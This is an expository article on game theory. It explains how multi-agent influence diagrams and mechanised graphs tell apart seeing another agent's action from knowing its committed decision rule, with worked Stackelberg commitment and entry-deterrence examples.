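# Commitment in games as seeing another agent's decision rule rather than its action

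## Actions, decision rules and observation in diagrams of games

Game theory studies situations in which several agents make choices and each agent's result depends on all of their choices. An agent's decision rule for a particular decision gives a probability to each available action, for everything the agent might have learned by the time it chooses. The action is what the agent then does on a particular occasion. A commitment is a decision rule that its owner can no longer revise and that another agent knows before making its own choice.

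Seeing an agent's action is different from knowing its decision rule. A tennis player returning a serve sees where the ball goes. If she has studied her opponent, she may also know, before he tosses the ball, that he serves to her backhand seven times in ten. She still has to see the serve to know where it goes, and she can learn very little about the frequency from a single serve.

Standard diagrams of games have an arrow to show that one agent sees another's action, but nothing to show that it sees the other's decision rule. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) introduced these diagrams. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) interpreted the arrows causally and added variables that represent the decision rules.

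### What an arrow into a decision means

A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, is a directed acyclic graph, meaning a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Nature determines the values of the chance variables. Each decision variable belongs to an agent, who chooses its value. Each utility variable is a payoff to one agent, and an agent with several of them cares about their sum. X is a parent of Y if an arrow runs from X to Y. The modeler also supplies parameters, which specify how each chance or utility variable depends on its parents. Decision variables have no parameters because the agents choose how those variables depend on their parents.

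A small diagram is enough here. A leader makes decision D1 and receives payoff U1, and a follower makes decision D2 and receives payoff U2. Both decisions have arrows into both payoffs. The next section gives the payoff values. For now, the important question is whether there is also an arrow from D1 to D2.

For Koller and Milch, an arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses. Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, draws these arrows dotted to distinguish them from the solid arrows into chance and utility variables, which represent probabilistic dependence. We call a dotted arrow an observation edge.

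The edge D1 → D2 lets the follower's decision rule depend on the leader's action. The rule is then π2(d2 | d1), which gives a probability distribution over the follower's actions for each action the leader might take. Without the edge, the rule is a single distribution, π2(d2). Suppose each agent can go left or right. A follower who doesn't see the leader's move has two pure (non-random) rules, go left or go right. A follower who sees it has four: always go left, always go right, copy the leader, or do the opposite.

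The observation edge carries the leader's action to the follower but not the probabilities behind it, so the follower's rule cannot respond to those probabilities. Suppose the leader goes left with probability 0.9, and on this occasion goes left. The follower's rule takes "left" as its input and produces the same response as it would if the leader had been certain to go left, because a function of d1 alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

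The older way to draw a game is as a tree that branches at every move. Trees can also represent hidden moves, but they grow quickly. Koller and Milch imagine a road built past the plots of n landowners, each of whom sees only what stands immediately to the north before building. The MAID for this game grows in proportion to n, while the tree grows exponentially. A missing arrow in the MAID shows that a landowner cannot see a distant plot.

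### Best responses and equilibria

An agent's policy is the collection of all its decision rules. Here each agent makes only one decision, so its policy is a single decision rule. Once both agents have a rule, the diagram becomes an ordinary probability model. With the observation edge, the probability of the action pair (d1, d2) is π1(d1) · π2(d2 | d1), and an agent's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs weighted by these probabilities.

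An agent's decision rule is a best response if no other rule would give the agent a higher expected payoff against the other agents' rules. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the other agents' policies. A best response can still include a foolish action in a situation that has probability zero, because that situation doesn't affect the expected payoff.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the problem with two warehouse robots. Robot one fulfils orders and moves either quickly, at the risk of breaking things, or slowly. Robot two sees this choice and then decides whether to patrol. Patrolling repairs any damage but uses energy and may obstruct robot one. Robot two gets 5 from patrolling whatever robot one does, while staying put gives it 4 after a quick move and 6 after a slow one. If robot two always patrols, robot one's expected payoff is 2 from moving quickly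 and 1 from moving slowly. So "move quickly" and "always patrol" form a Nash equilibrium, but only because robot one never moves slowly in it. After a slow move, robot two would do better to stay put and get 6 instead of 5.

A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes such cases. It is a Nash equilibrium whose rules remain best responses in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that agents can solve independently of the rest, even if play never reaches it. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) had already extended this idea from game trees to MAIDs. In the warehouse example, robot two must patrol after a quick move and stay put after a slow one. Robot one then expects a payoff of 2 at either speed, so it can choose either in equilibrium.

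### Giving each rule a variable of its own

So far, the decision rules have been separate from the diagram. An analyst finds them by solving the game, and the diagram doesn't show that the follower's rule might depend on the leader's. Hammond and colleagues add this dependence to the graph and call the result a mechanised graph.

Every variable in the bare diagram gets one new parent. The new parent of a decision D is its decision rule variable, Π_D, whose value is the whole rule in force. The leader's is Π1 and the follower's is Π2. The new parent of any other variable V is a parameter variable, Θ_V, whose value is the distribution that governs V. Here the parameter variables are Θ_U1 and Θ_U2, and their values are the two payoff tables. The original variables (D1, D2, U1 and U2) are called object-level variables, and the added parents are called mechanism variables.

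Each decision rule variable has a rationality relation, which picks out the rules the agent might adopt given the values of the variable's parents. There must always be at least one such rule. Hammond and colleagues use a relation rather than a function because an agent can be indifferent between several rules. The usual choice is the best-response relation, which admits exactly those rules that maximise the agent's expected payoff given the other mechanisms. If each agent has one decision, the sets of rules that satisfy every best-response relation at once are the Nash equilibria of the game. Other relations could describe agents who settle for a payoff within some margin of the best, or agents who choose at random.

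The relations need inputs, and for these the graph gets arrows between mechanism variables. In symbols, if E is the set of arrows in the original diagram and M the set of mechanism variables, the mechanised graph has the arrows

E ∪ {M_V → V, for every object-level variable V} ∪ E′,

where every arrow in E′ runs from some member of M into a decision rule variable other than itself. For the bare diagram with its observation edge, the possibilities are these.

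| Arrow | Status | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| D1 → D2 | in the original diagram | the follower sees the realised action |
| Π1 → D1, Π2 → D2 | always present | each rule produces its owner's action |
| Π1 → Π2, Π2 → Π1 | permitted | an agent's choice of rule depends on the other's rule |
| Θ_U1 or Θ_U2 → Π1 or Π2 | permitted | an agent's choice of rule depends on the payoffs |
| Π1 → D2, Π2 → D1 | ruled out | |
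| D1 → Π2, D2 → Π1 | ruled out | |

There is no arrow Π1 → D2 because the follower's rule Π2 and the action it observes together determine the probabilities for D2. A follower who knows the leader's rule might act differently as a result, but only by adopting a different rule of its own, so this knowledge affects D2 only through Π1 → Π2 → D2. Similarly, there is no arrow D1 → Π2 because the follower's rule already includes its reaction to every possible move, so the follower does not change the rule after seeing the leader's move.

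Hammond and colleagues assume in these graphs that every agent knows the values of the parameter variables, so uncertainty about another agent's payoffs needs extra modelling. Commitment also requires that the leader's rule stop responding to the follower's, so an arrow from Π1 to Π2 is not enough to show it. In an ordinary simultaneous game, arrows between the rule variables run in both directions because each rule must be a best response to the other, even though neither agent has seen anything.

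### When one rule matters to another

Many of the permitted arrows do not matter in a given game. Koller and Milch give a test for which ones do, and motivate it with a story about two neighbours. Alice is considering poisoning Bob's tree because it blocks her view of the ocean. Bob cannot see whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is sick, and he may call a tree doctor. To decide whether to poison the tree, Alice needs to know how likely Bob is to call the doctor if it gets sick. Bob does not need to know how likely Alice was to poison it, because once he sees that the tree is sick, the cause makes no difference to whether it will die.

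Alice's decision strategically relies on Bob's, but not vice versa. A decision D strategically relies on a decision D′ if there are two sets of decision rules, identical except at D′, such that some rule for D is optimal with the first set but not with the second.

To check this from the graph alone, give D′ an extra parent standing for its rule. Hold fixed the decision D and everything its owner observes when making it. Then ask whether the extra parent can still make a difference to those payoffs of the owner that lie downstream of D. If it can, D′ is s-reachable from D. In the notation of Hammond and colleagues, the rule variable Π_D′ is relevant to Π_D if and only if

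Π_D′ ⊥̸ (Uⁱ ∩ Desc_D) | D, Pa_D.

Here Uⁱ is the set of payoffs of the agent i who owns D, Desc_D is everything downstream of D, and Pa_D is the set of D's parents. The struck-out symbol means that some path between the two sides is open when the variables after the bar are held fixed. Paths may run with or against the arrows. Holding B fixed closes a chain A → B → C and a fork A ← B → C. A collider A → B ← C is closed unless B, or something downstream of B, is held fixed.

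If the leader's move is hidden from the follower, the path Π1 → D1 → U2 is open, so by this test the leader's rule matters to the follower. The follower's rule matters to the leader for the same reason, so the two agents' problems have to be solved together. The 2025 paper *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which uses the same graphs for one-shot games with sequential moves, compares this joint search to methods that train several learning agents centrally.

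If the follower sees the leader's move, D1 is among the variables held fixed, which closes every path from Π1 to U2. The follower can then work out a good reply to each action without knowing how the leader chose it. The leader still needs to know the follower's rule, because the path Π2 → D2 → U1 is open. So one solves the follower's problem first and then the leader's, which is backward induction.

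An agent who sees another agent's move may still need to know the decision rule behind it. Koller and Milch show this with a card game. The first player looks at a card and decides whether to bet. The second player sees the bet but not the card, then decides whether to bet. The payoffs depend on both bets and on the card. The second player needs to know the first player's rule because what a bet reveals about the card depends on how often the first player bets on bad cards. In the graph, the first player's bet is a collider between the rule and the card, so observing the bet opens the path from the rule, through the bet, back to the card and on to the second player's payoff.

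A positive result from the test shows only that a rule could matter. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) describes the test as sound, meaning that it misses no case of relevance, and complete, meaning that whenever it reports relevance, the rule matters for some choice of payoffs and probabilities on that graph. With other payoffs and probabilities on the same graph, the rule may make no difference.

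### A wrinkle about situations that never arise

The definition of reliance given above has a problem with situations of probability zero. In the earlier example, the follower sees the leader's move. If the leader is certain to go left, a follower's rule that replies well to "left" and badly to "right" is optimal, because "right" never happens. If the leader switches to going right half the time, the same rule stops being optimal. Taken literally, the definition therefore implies that the follower's decision relies on the leader's, contrary to what Koller and Milch say about this diagram. The version in Hammond and colleagues adds a clause to cover choices in situations of probability zero, but the shorter wording is still used, for instance in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026).

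One can also accept the literal reading and build a test for it. Hammond and colleagues do this for agents who play best responses and nothing stricter. A mechanism variable M_V is relevant to Π_D in this sense if it passes the test above, or if

M_V ⊥̸ Pa_D,

that is, if it can affect the probabilities of what the agent observes. (The agent must also have some payoff downstream of D, or it would have nothing to optimise.) Fox's proof turns on the same point as the example of the foolish reply: changing a mechanism can turn an impossible observation into a possible one, and a rule that was harmlessly bad there becomes costly.

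The two tests disagree about the bare diagram. If the follower sees the leader's move, the original test gives a single arrow between the rule variables, Π2 → Π1. The best-response test adds Π1 → Π2, because the leader's rule affects the probability of the leader's action. But the added arrow does not show that the follower would gain from learning the leader's rule, since a follower who replies optimally to every action already has a rule that is optimal against every leader. The leader's rule changes only how many worse-looking rules tie with that one. The original test, which goes with subgame perfect equilibrium, is the better guide to what knowing a rule is worth.

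### Changes that agents know about, and changes they do not

A MAID becomes a causal game when its arrows represent causal influence whatever rules the agents adopt. One can then work out the effect of an outside intervention, which depends on whether the agents know about it when they choose their rules. Agents choose their rules after a pre-policy intervention and can adapt to it, so one computes its effect by changing the game and then solving it. A post-policy intervention leaves the agents' existing rules unchanged, so one solves the game before changing it. In a mechanised graph, pre-policy interventions act on the mechanism variables and post-policy interventions act on the object-level variables.

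Hammond and colleagues work through an example based on the economist Michael Spence's model of the job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy, with equal probability, and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees the worker's education but not their temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. The job is worth 5 to the worker. Going to university reduces a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard-working one away.

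This game has several Nash equilibria. In one family of them, nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone who applies without a degree. Since no graduates apply, the firm's rule can be to hire graduates with any probability q. If we force the worker to go to university without telling the firm, the worker's expected payoff becomes 5q − 3/2. This ranges from −3/2 to 7/2, depending on a part of the firm's rule that was never used in equilibrium. In the remaining equilibria, the firm hires all graduates, so the forced worker's expected payoff is 7/2.

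Suppose instead that a lottery sends the worker to university with probability one half, regardless of temperament, and that the firm knows about the lottery before it chooses its hiring rule. A degree then carries no information about temperament. The firm's best response is to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 17/4.

These examples differ both in the intervention and in who knows about it, so it helps to compare the same lottery when it is secret and when it is announced. If the lottery is secret, the worker's expected payoff depends on which equilibrium the firm's hiring rule comes from. Under a rule from the equilibria in which nobody studies, the worker expects 7/4 + 5q/2, which can be as low as 7/4. In another equilibrium, hard-working workers study half the time, lazy ones never study, and the firm hires four fifths of those without a degree. Under that rule, the worker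 expects 15/4. If everyone was expected to study, the worker expects at most 13/4. If the lottery is announced, the worker expects 17/4 in every case.

Imposing a rule on an agent also differs from observing that the agent has adopted it. In no Nash equilibrium of the job market does the worker use the lottery as a rule, so an analyst who conditions on observing that rule has no equilibria left to consider. An analyst who imposes the rule gets a definite answer.

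*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the framework to interventions that only some agents can see. It treats commitment as an intervention on the leader's rule variable that may or may not be visible to the follower.

Hammond and colleagues state explicitly that "pre-policy" and "post-policy" differ in what the agents know, although the names suggest a difference in timing. In both versions of the lottery example, the worker goes to university, or does not, before the firm decides whether to hire, and the firm sees whether the worker has a degree. The firm that knows about the lottery has also seen the rule that produced the degree, and it hires differently.

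## One game with the leader's move hidden, the move seen, and the rule seen

This game uses the diagram from the previous section, in which the leader's decision D1 and the follower's decision D2 each affect both players' payoffs. The leader chooses top (T) or bottom (B), and the follower chooses left (L) or right (R). Each cell of the table gives the leader's payoff first. The game comes from a 2010 paper by Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer on computing commitments, and Mishra and colleagues redrew it as a causal game.

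| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader gets exactly 1 more from top than from bottom, whatever the follower does. It also gets exactly 2 more if the follower goes right, whichever move the leader makes. So the leader would like to play top against a follower who goes right, but the follower only wants to go right if bottom is likely enough.

### The follower sees nothing

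If there is no observation edge, the follower chooses without seeing the leader's move. Top strictly dominates bottom, meaning that it gives the leader a higher payoff whatever the follower does. The leader therefore plays top in any Nash equilibrium. The follower plays left, which gives it 1 instead of 0, and the leader gets 2.

Both agents would prefer bottom and right, which gives the leader 3 and the follower 2. The leader cannot reach this outcome by promising to play bottom, because if the follower believed the promise and played right, the leader would get 4 instead of 3 by switching to top. Conitzer (2016) makes this point about a very similar game in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*. The leader in that game would want to break its promise whatever the follower did, so the follower ignores the announcement.

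### The follower sees the move

Adding the edge D1 → D2 lets the follower see the leader's move. After top, the follower does best to go left, and after bottom it does best to go right. If the follower uses this rule, the leader gets 2 from top and 3 from bottom, so it plays bottom. The leader's payoff rises from 2 to 3 and the follower's from 1 to 2.

The value of 3 depends on subgame perfection. As in the warehouse example, other Nash equilibria depend on the follower replying badly to a move the leader never makes. If the follower goes left after top, and goes left at least half the time after bottom, the leader's best response is top, and it gets only 2.

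### The follower knows the rule

The next version again omits the edge, but the leader now fixes the rule "play top with probability p" and cannot change it. The follower learns p before choosing but does not see which action the leader draws.

The follower's expected payoff is p from going left and 2(1 − p) from going right, so it prefers right when p is below 2/3 and left when p is above 2/3. The leader's expected payoff is 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p if the follower goes right, and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p if the follower goes left.

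| p | Follower's payoff from L | Follower's payoff from R | Follower's reply | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | R | 3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | R | 7/2 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | tie | 11/3 after R, 5/3 after L |
| 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | L | 7/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | L | 2 |

The leader's payoff rises with p until p reaches 2/3, then drops by 2. If the follower plays right at the tie, the leader's best rule is to play top with probability 2/3, which earns 11/3.

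A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the best rule for the leader to commit to and the follower's best response to that rule. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, and the standard example is a firm that fixes its output before its rival does. In this game, if the leader can commit only to pure rules, it plays bottom, the follower plays right, and the leader gets 3. If the leader can commit to mixed rules, it gets 11/3.

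The follower gets 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium, less than the 1 it gets when it sees nothing. It loses because the leader, expecting the follower to know p, picks a rule that leaves the follower barely willing to go right. Knowing p does not hurt the follower when p is already fixed. *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2018) gives the exact conditions under which commitment leaves the follower worse off than every Nash equilibrium does, for games where each player has two actions.

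The leader does best by randomising, even though top earns it more than bottom against every reply. If the leader commits to bottom for certain, the follower strictly prefers right, by 2 to 0. The leader can then gain by moving probability to top until the follower is indifferent. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove a general version of this for games without certain exact ties. If the best rule to commit to is pure, then that rule and the follower's reply are a Nash equilibrium of the game with hidden moves. So whenever the best commitment earns the leader more than every Nash equilibrium, it is a mixture.

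### The same mixture with the draw exposed

Suppose the leader keeps the rule "top with probability 2/3", but the follower now sees the action as well. Two thirds of the time the follower sees top, goes left, and the leader gets 2. The rest of the time it sees bottom, goes right, and the leader gets 3. The leader's expected payoff is

2/3 · 2 + 1/3 · 3 = 7/3.

For a general p, the leader gets 3 − p if the follower sees the action. If the follower knows only the rule, the leader gets 3 + p, for p up to 2/3. Randomising therefore raises the leader's payoff by p when the draw stays hidden and lowers it by p when the follower sees the draw.

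The table below separates the two things the follower might know. In the last column, the leader must play the 2/3 mixture in every row. In the first row, the follower expects the usual equilibrium and goes left.

| What the follower knows | Leader's best rule | Its value | Value of "top with probability 2/3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rule nor action | T | 2 | 5/3 |
| The action only | B | 3 | 7/3 |
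| The rule only | T with probability 2/3 | 11/3 | 11/3 |
| Both | B | 3 | 7/3 |

The second and fourth rows agree because, in this game, a follower who sees the action gains nothing from also seeing the rule. An observation edge does not model commitment to a rule, because it lets the follower's rule respond only to top or bottom. In Leonardos and Melolidakis's formal definition of a game with commitment, the follower's rule is a function of the leader's whole mixture, so its input can be any p between 0 and 1. An edge from the action cannot express a rule such as "Go right if p is at most 2/3, otherwise left."

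The edge also lets the follower see the leader's move, which the leader needs to keep hidden. At p = 2/3 the follower is willing to go right only because it does not know whether the leader has played top this time.

Conitzer draws the same distinction between committing to a mixture and choosing at random which action to commit to. In the second case the follower sees the result of the random choice, so the leader can do no better than commit to its best single action. The distinction goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding book on game theory. As Leonardos and Melolidakis recount, the book analyses two-player games with opposed interests by imagining that one player picks a mixture first and the other knows the mixture but not its outcome.

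Fixing a rule without telling anyone does the leader no good at all. Mishra and colleagues consider a leader that commits to bottom in private. The follower still expects top and goes left, so the leader gets 1, which is less than it gets with no commitment. (Their text gives 2 for this case, but 2 is the payoff for top and left.)

### When the edge is close enough

An ordinary edge gives the right answer for some commitments. If the leader makes one pure move that it cannot take back, has no private information and never moves again, then knowing its rule is the same as knowing its action. In the recurring game, a leader that commits to bottom gets 3 whether the follower sees the rule or the move. Conitzer suspects that most game theorists would see pure commitment as a different game, with a different order of moves, that can be solved by working backwards.

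If the leader can take its move back, it is in the same position as the leader who only promised to play bottom, and it will switch to top for the extra 1.

If the leader has private information, seeing the action is not equivalent to seeing the rule, even when the rule is pure. Suppose the leader secretly rolls a die and commits to playing top on a roll of 1 to 4 and bottom on a 5 or 6. This rule is pure because the roll determines the action. Yet a follower who knows the rule but sees neither the roll nor the action faces the 2/3 mixture, and the leader gets 11/3. If the follower sees the action, the leader gets 7/3. The die doesn't affect the payoffs, but the same thing happens with information that does. For example, a card player's bet doesn't show which other hands she would have bet on.

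Later moves cause a similar problem. A leader who will act again after the follower can commit to how it will respond, as it does when it makes a threat, and its first move might not reveal this commitment.

### The tie at two thirds

The leader gets 11/3 only if the follower goes right when indifferent. If the follower went left, the leader would get 5/3, which is worse than not committing. In the usual terminology, the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium and against the leader in a weak one (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*).

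The assumption that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor hardly matters in this game, because the leader can make the follower strictly prefer right by giving up very little of its own payoff. At p = 0.66, the follower gets 0.68 from going right and 0.66 from going left, so it goes right and the leader gets 3.66. By raising p toward 2/3, the leader can get as close to 11/3 as it likes.

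If the follower went left at the tie, the leader would have no best rule. Every p below 2/3 would be slightly worse than some larger p, and 2/3 itself would be much worse than any nearby value below it. A subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with commitment requires the leader to have a best rule, so in equilibrium the follower must go right at the tie. The convention picks out this equilibrium without assuming any goodwill from the follower.

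In some other games the convention matters a lot. If the follower also has a third action that always pays it the same as right but always pays the leader 0, no choice of p makes the follower strictly prefer right. The leader can guarantee itself 2 by committing to top, and it gets 11/3 under the favourable convention. Leonardos and Melolidakis report a theorem by Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir that in such cases the leader's payoffs in subgame perfect equilibria of the commitment game form a closed interval. Here the interval runs from 2 to 11/3, so a single number for the value of commitment would hide an assumption about how the follower chooses when it is indifferent.

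### Which rule depends on which

The two relevance tests from the previous section give these arrows for each version of the game.

| Version | Original test, for subgame perfect play | Best-response test |
|---|---|---|
| Move hidden | Π1 → Π2 and Π2 → Π1 | Π1 → Π2 and Π2 → Π1 |
| Move seen | Π2 → Π1 | Π1 → Π2 and Π2 → Π1 |
| Rule fixed and known, move hidden | Π1 → Π2 | Π1 → Π2 |

If the move is hidden, each agent's rule can affect the other's best choice, but with these payoffs only the leader's rule does. The follower's best reply changes as p crosses 2/3, while top is best for the leader whatever the follower does.

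If the follower sees the leader's move, "left after top, right after bottom" is a best response to every p, so the original test drops the arrow Π1 → Π2.

The best-response test keeps that arrow because it also counts rules with bad replies to moves that never happen. The rule "always left" is a best response only to p = 1, and it supports an equilibrium in which the leader gets 2. Finding all the Nash equilibria therefore requires the extra arrow.

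With a known commitment, the leader's rule variable Π1 is fixed, so no arrows point into it. The follower cannot see the leader's action D1, so the path from Π1 through D1 to the follower's payoff is open and the arrow Π1 → Π2 remains. If the follower could also see the action, the original test would remove this arrow too, and neither rule would depend on the other.

Under the original test, the dependence between the players' rules runs in one direction when the follower sees the leader's move and in the opposite direction when the follower knows the leader's commitment. People say that the leader "goes first" in both cases.

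Although no arrow points into Π1, the leader still takes the follower into account by working out, before it commits, how the follower would respond to each possible p. But the rule it commits to is not a best response to the reply it ends up with. Against a follower who is going right, playing top for certain would give the leader 4, while the committed rule gives only 11/3. The leader would therefore like to switch once the follower has chosen, and the commitment works only because it can't.

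### Finding the best rule to commit to

In general, a leader looking for a strong Stackelberg equilibrium solves

max over π1 of [ max over π2 in BR2(π1) of E(U1 | π1, π2) ],

where BR2(π1) is the set of the follower's best responses to π1, and E(U1 | π1, π2) is the leader's expected payoff under the two rules. For pure commitment, the outer maximum covers only pure rules.

The problem is awkward because the leader's payoff jumps wherever the follower changes its reply. In 2006, Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method that gets around the jumps by treating each reply separately. It rests on a simple observation, which Letchford (2013), in *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games*, spells out: once the leader's rule is fixed, the follower faces an ordinary decision problem, so it never needs to randomise. The leader can therefore go through the follower's actions one at a time and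 ask how much it could earn if it had to make that action a best response. For a follower action r, the question becomes

maximise Σ π1(a) · u1(a, r)

subject to Σ π1(a) · [u2(a, r) − u2(a, d)] ≥ 0 for every follower action d,

with Σ π1(a) = 1 and every π1(a) ≥ 0.

The sums run over the leader's actions a, and u1 and u2 are the two payoff tables. The first constraint ensures that the follower gets at least as much from r as from any alternative. The objective and constraints are linear in the probabilities π1(a), so this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. The leader solves one program for each follower action and picks the solution with the highest value.

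The recurring game needs two programs, one for each of the follower's actions. To make left a best response, the leader maximises 1 + p subject to p ≥ 2/3, which gives p = 1 and a payoff of 2. To make right a best response, the leader maximises 3 + p subject to p ≤ 2/3, which gives p = 2/3 and a payoff of 11/3. In larger games, some programs may have no solution because no leader rule makes the corresponding action a best response.

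One could instead try a grid of mixtures and compute the follower's reply to each. With two leader actions and steps of one hundredth, the grid has only 101 mixtures, although it misses 2/3 and so gives 3.66. With ten actions, it has more than four trillion. The linear programs' running time grows only polynomially with the size of the payoff table. Conitzer contrasts this with finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, which belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists generally don't expect to be solvable efficiently.

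Conitzer and Korzhyk merge the separate programs into one in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*. There the leader commits to a probability for every pair of actions, draws a pair, plays its own action from that pair and tells the follower which action to take. The probabilities must make the follower willing to take the advice. With two agents, the leader gains nothing from varying the advice, so committing to a mixture of its own actions is still optimal.

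The merged program gives a short proof that committing to a mixture cannot hurt the leader if ties are broken in its favor. In a correlated equilibrium, a neutral mediator draws a pair of actions and tells each agent its own action, and neither agent wants to disobey. Every Nash equilibrium is a special case. Adding the constraint that the leader, too, must want to obey turns the merged program into one that finds the leader's best correlated equilibrium. An extra constraint cannot raise the maximum, so the leader gets at least as much from committing as in any correlated equilibrium. *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) first proved this result and also covers the games where ties matter.

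Showing the follower a move can leave the leader worse off than hiding it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose opponent sees her move always loses, but if the opponent knows only that she picks each option a third of the time, she does as well as if her rule were secret. A leader whose rule is known always does at least as well as one whose move is hidden or seen, because it can commit to a Nash equilibrium rule or to a single action. In some other games, showing the move is better for the leader than hiding it.

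### How much the mixture adds

Garrido-Merchán's monograph, in a version dated November 2026, compares game theory with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. (The Markov decision process in its title is the standard model of one such agent in a changing environment.) The monograph's example of commitment uses the leader payoffs from the table above, but the follower gets 1 instead of 2 for bottom and right. This moves the follower's tie to p = 1/2, and the leader's best commitment is worth 3.5, compared with 2 in the Nash equilibrium.

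Conitzer and Letchford introduce the subject with the same game, except that each of the leader's payoffs is 1 lower, so the three values are 1, 2 and 2.5. The gain from commitment is 1.5 in both versions. Garrido-Merchán also expresses this gain as 75 per cent of the equilibrium payoff, but it would be 150 per cent in the older version, so the percentage reflects little more than where the payoff scale starts.

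Garrido-Merchán also concludes, wrongly, that a leader restricted to deterministic rules captures none of the gain. By the example's own formula, the leader gets 3 + p when the follower takes its second action, so a leader that commits to bottom for certain (p = 0) gets 3. That commitment captures 1 of the total gain of 1.5, and only the remaining 0.5 comes from randomising.

The two sets of payoffs suggest a general formula. If the follower gets b from bottom and right, the tie is at p = b/(1 + b), and the leader's best commitment is worth

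3 + b/(1 + b).

With b = 1 this is 3.5, and with b = 2 it is 11/3. As b grows, the value approaches 4 without reaching it. The more the follower loses by missing a time when the leader plays bottom, the less often the leader has to play it.

The leader must know b to use this formula, which gives the follower a reason to hide b. *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) studies followers who behave as if they had different payoffs, so that a leader trying to learn their preferences learns the wrong ones. In one of its examples, this raises the follower's true payoff from 3 to 4. A follower can also gain this way in the recurring game. If a follower with b = 2 convinces the leader that b = 1, the leader commits to top only half the time. The follower then goes right and gets 1 instead of the 2/3 it would have got by being honest,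 while the leader gets 3.5 instead of 11/3.

Garrido-Merchán's more useful addition is to read the leader's problem as a pair of nested training loops. The inner loop trains the follower until it responds as well as it can to the leader's current rule, and the outer loop then adjusts the leader. If ψ stands for the leader's parameters and φ*(ψ) for the parameters at which the follower settles, the leader's payoff changes at the rate

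du1/dψ = ∂u1/∂ψ + (dφ*/dψ) · ∂u1/∂φ.

The first term is the direct effect of changing the leader's rule, and the second is the effect through the follower's response. A learner that treats the follower as fixed uses only the first term. In the recurring game, following that term always means playing top more often, so the learner ends up at the Nash equilibrium with a payoff of 2.

Adding the second term does not help in this game. The formula assumes that the follower's response changes smoothly, but here it stays the same until p reaches 2/3 and then flips. The slope of the leader's payoff is +1 on both sides of the flip, so a leader that starts at p = 0.3 and climbs in small steps will pass 2/3, where its payoff drops by 2, and keep climbing to p = 1, where its payoff is again 2. Garrido-Merchán notes that solvers are delicate in this setting because the best commitment is exactly at a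 tie. Conitzer and Sandholm's method avoids this difficulty because each of its linear programs covers only one side of the flip.

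## A threat by the second mover, and two ways to draw a commitment

A leader can also commit to how it will respond to a move the follower has not made yet. Threats work this way. The standard example is an entry game, in which an incumbent firm has a market to itself and another firm, the entrant, decides whether to come in. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent either accommodates it by sharing the market or fights it with a price war.

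| What happens | Entrant's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 0 | 2 |
| It enters and the incumbent accommodates | 1 | 1 |
| It enters and the incumbent fights | −1 | 0 |

After entry, the incumbent gets 1 from accommodating and 0 from fighting. An entrant that expects it to accommodate will enter, and both firms get 1. The incumbent would get 2 if the entrant stayed out. It can keep the entrant out by adopting the rule "fight if entered", provided it cannot change the rule and the entrant learns the rule before deciding. The entrant would then get −1 from entering, so it stays out. The incumbent is the leader because it fixes its rule first, although it acts second.

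If the threat works, the incumbent never fights. The entrant responds to the rule without ever seeing the action that the rule prescribes.

The incumbent can deter entry by threatening to fight with a probability below 1. If it fights with probability q, the entrant's average payoff from entering is 1 − 2q, so the entrant stays out whenever q is above 1/2. A lower q is better for the incumbent if a firm enters anyway by mistake, because the incumbent's average payoff is then 1 − q.

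### Why the arrow has to start at the rule

Call the entrant's decision D_E and the incumbent's D_I. The incumbent sees whether the entrant has come in, so the diagram has the observation edge D_E → D_I. Adding D_I → D_E to show the entrant responding to the threat would create a loop, which a MAID does not allow. No order of events would fit both arrows either, since the entrant would have to see the incumbent's response to a decision the entrant had not yet made.

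Drawing the arrow from the incumbent's rule, Π_I, avoids the loop. The arrows are then Π_I → Π_E → D_E → D_I and Π_I → D_I, and none leads back to Π_I. The rule "fight if entered" is complete before anyone enters, even if nobody ever does.

However, the arrow Π_I → Π_E is there even without a commitment. By Koller and Milch's test, the entrant's best choice depends on the incumbent's rule because the incumbent's action affects the entrant's payoff. The arrow is the same in the ordinary game, where the entrant works out that the incumbent will accommodate, and in the game with commitment, where it learns that the incumbent will fight.

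The difference is in what determines Π_I. In the ordinary game, an arrow runs from the incumbent's payoff table to Π_I. If the incumbent's payoff from fighting were 3 instead of 0, it would adopt the rule "fight if entered" without any commitment. Once the incumbent has committed, changing its payoffs no longer changes its rule.

### Schelling on threats and promises

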